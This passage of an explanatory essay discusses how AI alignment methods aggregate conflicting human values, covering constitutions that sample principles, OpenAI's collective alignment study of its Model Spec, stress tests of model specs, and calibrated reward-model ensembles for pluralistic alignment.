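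The training method does resolve such conflicts, though in a rather hidden way. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes an Anthropic description of its constitution, which says that the model draws one principle each time it compares two responses. If every principle is equally likely to be drawn, the share of labels favouring a response is the share of principles that favour it, leaving out those with no preference, so the principles in effect become the annotators. If helpfulness ranks the driving responses A, B, C, respect for the family's judgement ranks them B, C, A, and caution ranks them C, A, B, the original cycle returns and the fitted scores tie. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes constitutions as inheriting the aggregation problem "one level up".

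Repeating a principle also gives it more weight. Huang and colleagues merged similar public statements to avoid this, but the word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's own constitution.

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four responses to each of at least five prompts, and a reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

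OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and turned some of them into proposals. After an internal review, it adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a change to rules that rank higher in the Spec. It also acknowledges that participants judged each issue without weighing one principle against another, and that it didn't check the final proposals with them.

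OpenAI says at least one edition of the Spec instructs the model to settle conflicts between its goals by following a "chain of command". This resembles voting in a fixed order, except that the company sets both the order and the highest rules. A chain of command can make the rules coherent, but it can't determine how the model should weigh two principles of equal rank, and the model must still interpret both.

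### How often principles conflict

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how much room written principles leave for judgement. They took 21 statements from the public constitution project as principles and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, decide which of two responses each one favoured. The pairs of responses came from two data sets of human judgements about safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, some principles favoured one response and some favoured the other. In the rest, either at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other, or no principle favoured either.

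When the principles didn't conflict, human annotators still went against them in 28.9 per cent of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The annotators had not been working from these 21 principles, and a single principle counted as a consensus if the other 20 favoured neither response. GPT-4o might also have misapplied some of the principles. The result does show that applying a plausible list of principles can produce different choices from those of the people whose judgements it would replace.

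The researchers also estimated how much priority annotators gave each principle. They treated every conflict between two principles as a match and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the results. Like fitted scores for responses, these priorities can't represent a cycle.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for contradictions by creating more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value off against another. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will halve costs, with no caveats. The researchers collected responses from 12 models and measured how far they differed in the values they favoured. They then had three AI judges check five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, with the majority deciding:

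| Requests | At least one model fails | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| The 12 models disagree strongly | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| The OpenAI models disagree strongly | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative. If five models respond in very different ways and none complies, there may be no response that could. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found ambiguous wording as well as contradictions between principles, which make the written objective incoherent. They also found cases where very different responses all complied. The objective is indecisive in those cases because the Spec doesn't establish which response is better.

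The figures don't show how often either problem arises in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict. A failure could also be the models' fault, and the judges' verdicts are uncertain. Any two judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, and the researchers counted a response as a failure even if the judges found it only ambiguous. All five OpenAI models failed on 9.7 per cent of the requests where they disagreed most. If each of the three AI judges had a veto, so that one objection was enough to fail a response, the figure would be 49.4 per cent.

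### Giving people different models

Pluralistic alignment is research on AI systems that accommodate different values instead of merging them into one. Its simplest form is personalisation, where each user gets a model adjusted to their own preferences. In the driving example, annotator 1 would get a recommendation, annotator 2 a list of considerations and annotator 3 a referral. The cycle would no longer matter, because nobody would have to combine the rankings.

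Personalisation needs information about each user, and most users supply little. Developers therefore have to assume that users resemble one another in certain ways, or adjust only a small part of the model for each person. They could also tell one model to adopt a particular point of view, but earlier research found that this often produces inconsistent or stereotyped results.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose something between one model and a model for everybody. They train a small ensemble of reward models, each with a weight, and aim for pairwise calibration. This means that for any two responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first should equal the share of annotators who do. The calibration error is the average of

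(weight preferring the first response − share of annotators preferring it)²

In the driving example, three equally weighted reward models, one for each annotator's ranking, give an error of zero. Any single ranking does much worse. For example, the ranking A, B, C matches two majorities and contradicts the third, so its error is (1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9) / 3, or about 0.22.

An ensemble doesn't need a reward model for every annotator. Suppose we pick k annotators at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers the first response in a pair, the expected squared error of the ensemble's estimate of p is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). So 25 reward functions are enough to keep that error to 0.01 or less, however many people there are. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, but they also show that finding a perfectly calibrated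 ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares.

In practice, the method builds the ensemble one reward model at a time. The first model learns to predict the share of annotators who preferred each response. Each later model learns from the errors that remain, and the method then recalculates every model's weight in the ensemble. The training data must include several people's judgments of each pair of responses, but it doesn't need to identify those people.

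The researchers trained ensembles of eight reward models, based on Llama-3-8B, on four data sets. On all four, two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error that any single ranking could achieve on new prompts, and the improvement levelled off at about six. The reward models also ranked new responses differently from one another, so they weren't copies.

The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a single ranking can't express a split of opinion. An ordinary reward model can, since it predicts probabilities. In the driving example it predicts 50 per cent for every pair when the true figure is two thirds, a squared error of only 0.028. The ensemble's advantage is that each member has a definite ranking and can guide a separate policy. The researchers tested this by having the reward models choose among existing responses, and did not train a policy for each one.

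An ensemble can also match the vote on every pair without containing the views people hold. Suppose half of one population ranks the driving responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly in a second population where half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. An ensemble with the first population's two rankings would match the second population's votes perfectly, but none of its members would put B first, even though half of the second population does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that fixing it would require annotators to rank more than two responses at a time.

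An ensemble could also contain an extreme member. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing outliers reduces calibration by only a limited amount, but the guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. If even the best single reward function contradicts a randomly chosen annotator a quarter of the time, the theorem allows a perfectly calibrated ensemble to give up to half its weight to functions that contradict annotators more than three quarters of the time.

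The developer still has to decide how to use the policies. The system could show the user a response from each policy. It could combine the responses into one answer, but that again requires a compromise. It could choose the policy that best fits the user's stated preferences, or pick one at random according to the weights, which is a lottery like those a single model can use.

### What remains a collective decision

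Giving people separate models settles a disagreement only if each person's choice of model mainly affects that person. An elderly father's driving also affects other road users, who have no say in which model his family consults. If the family picks a model that avoids telling people to stop driving, someone else may be hurt as a result.

Limits on harmful requests have the same problem. A person who wants help with fraud will choose the most permissive model available, so a limit works only if every model has it. Some harms also appear only when many people use a system. For example, OpenAI's internal review considered whether permissive rules could allow large-scale political manipulation, a risk participants couldn't have judged from individual responses.

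Somebody must therefore decide what all the models have in common, which models to offer, and which one people get if they don't choose. The last decision matters because many users never change a default. Halpern and colleagues suggest that people may share a standard on safety, which would make the common limits easier to set. But the DICES raters disagreed about which conversations were unsafe, which gives some reason to doubt this. Personalisation leaves fewer questions for people to settle together, but those may be among the most contested.

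A model fitted to a user's views may also reinforce them. Someone who already believes a conspiracy theory might choose a model that never challenges it. Halpern and colleagues argue that a small ensemble reduces this risk compared with a model for every individual, but they don't test the claim. A small ensemble may not help much if users can keep choosing the model that agrees with them, since they would still be in an echo chamber, only one shared with more people. Showing several responses side by side seems a better safeguard, because users would at least see an answer they wouldn't have chosen.
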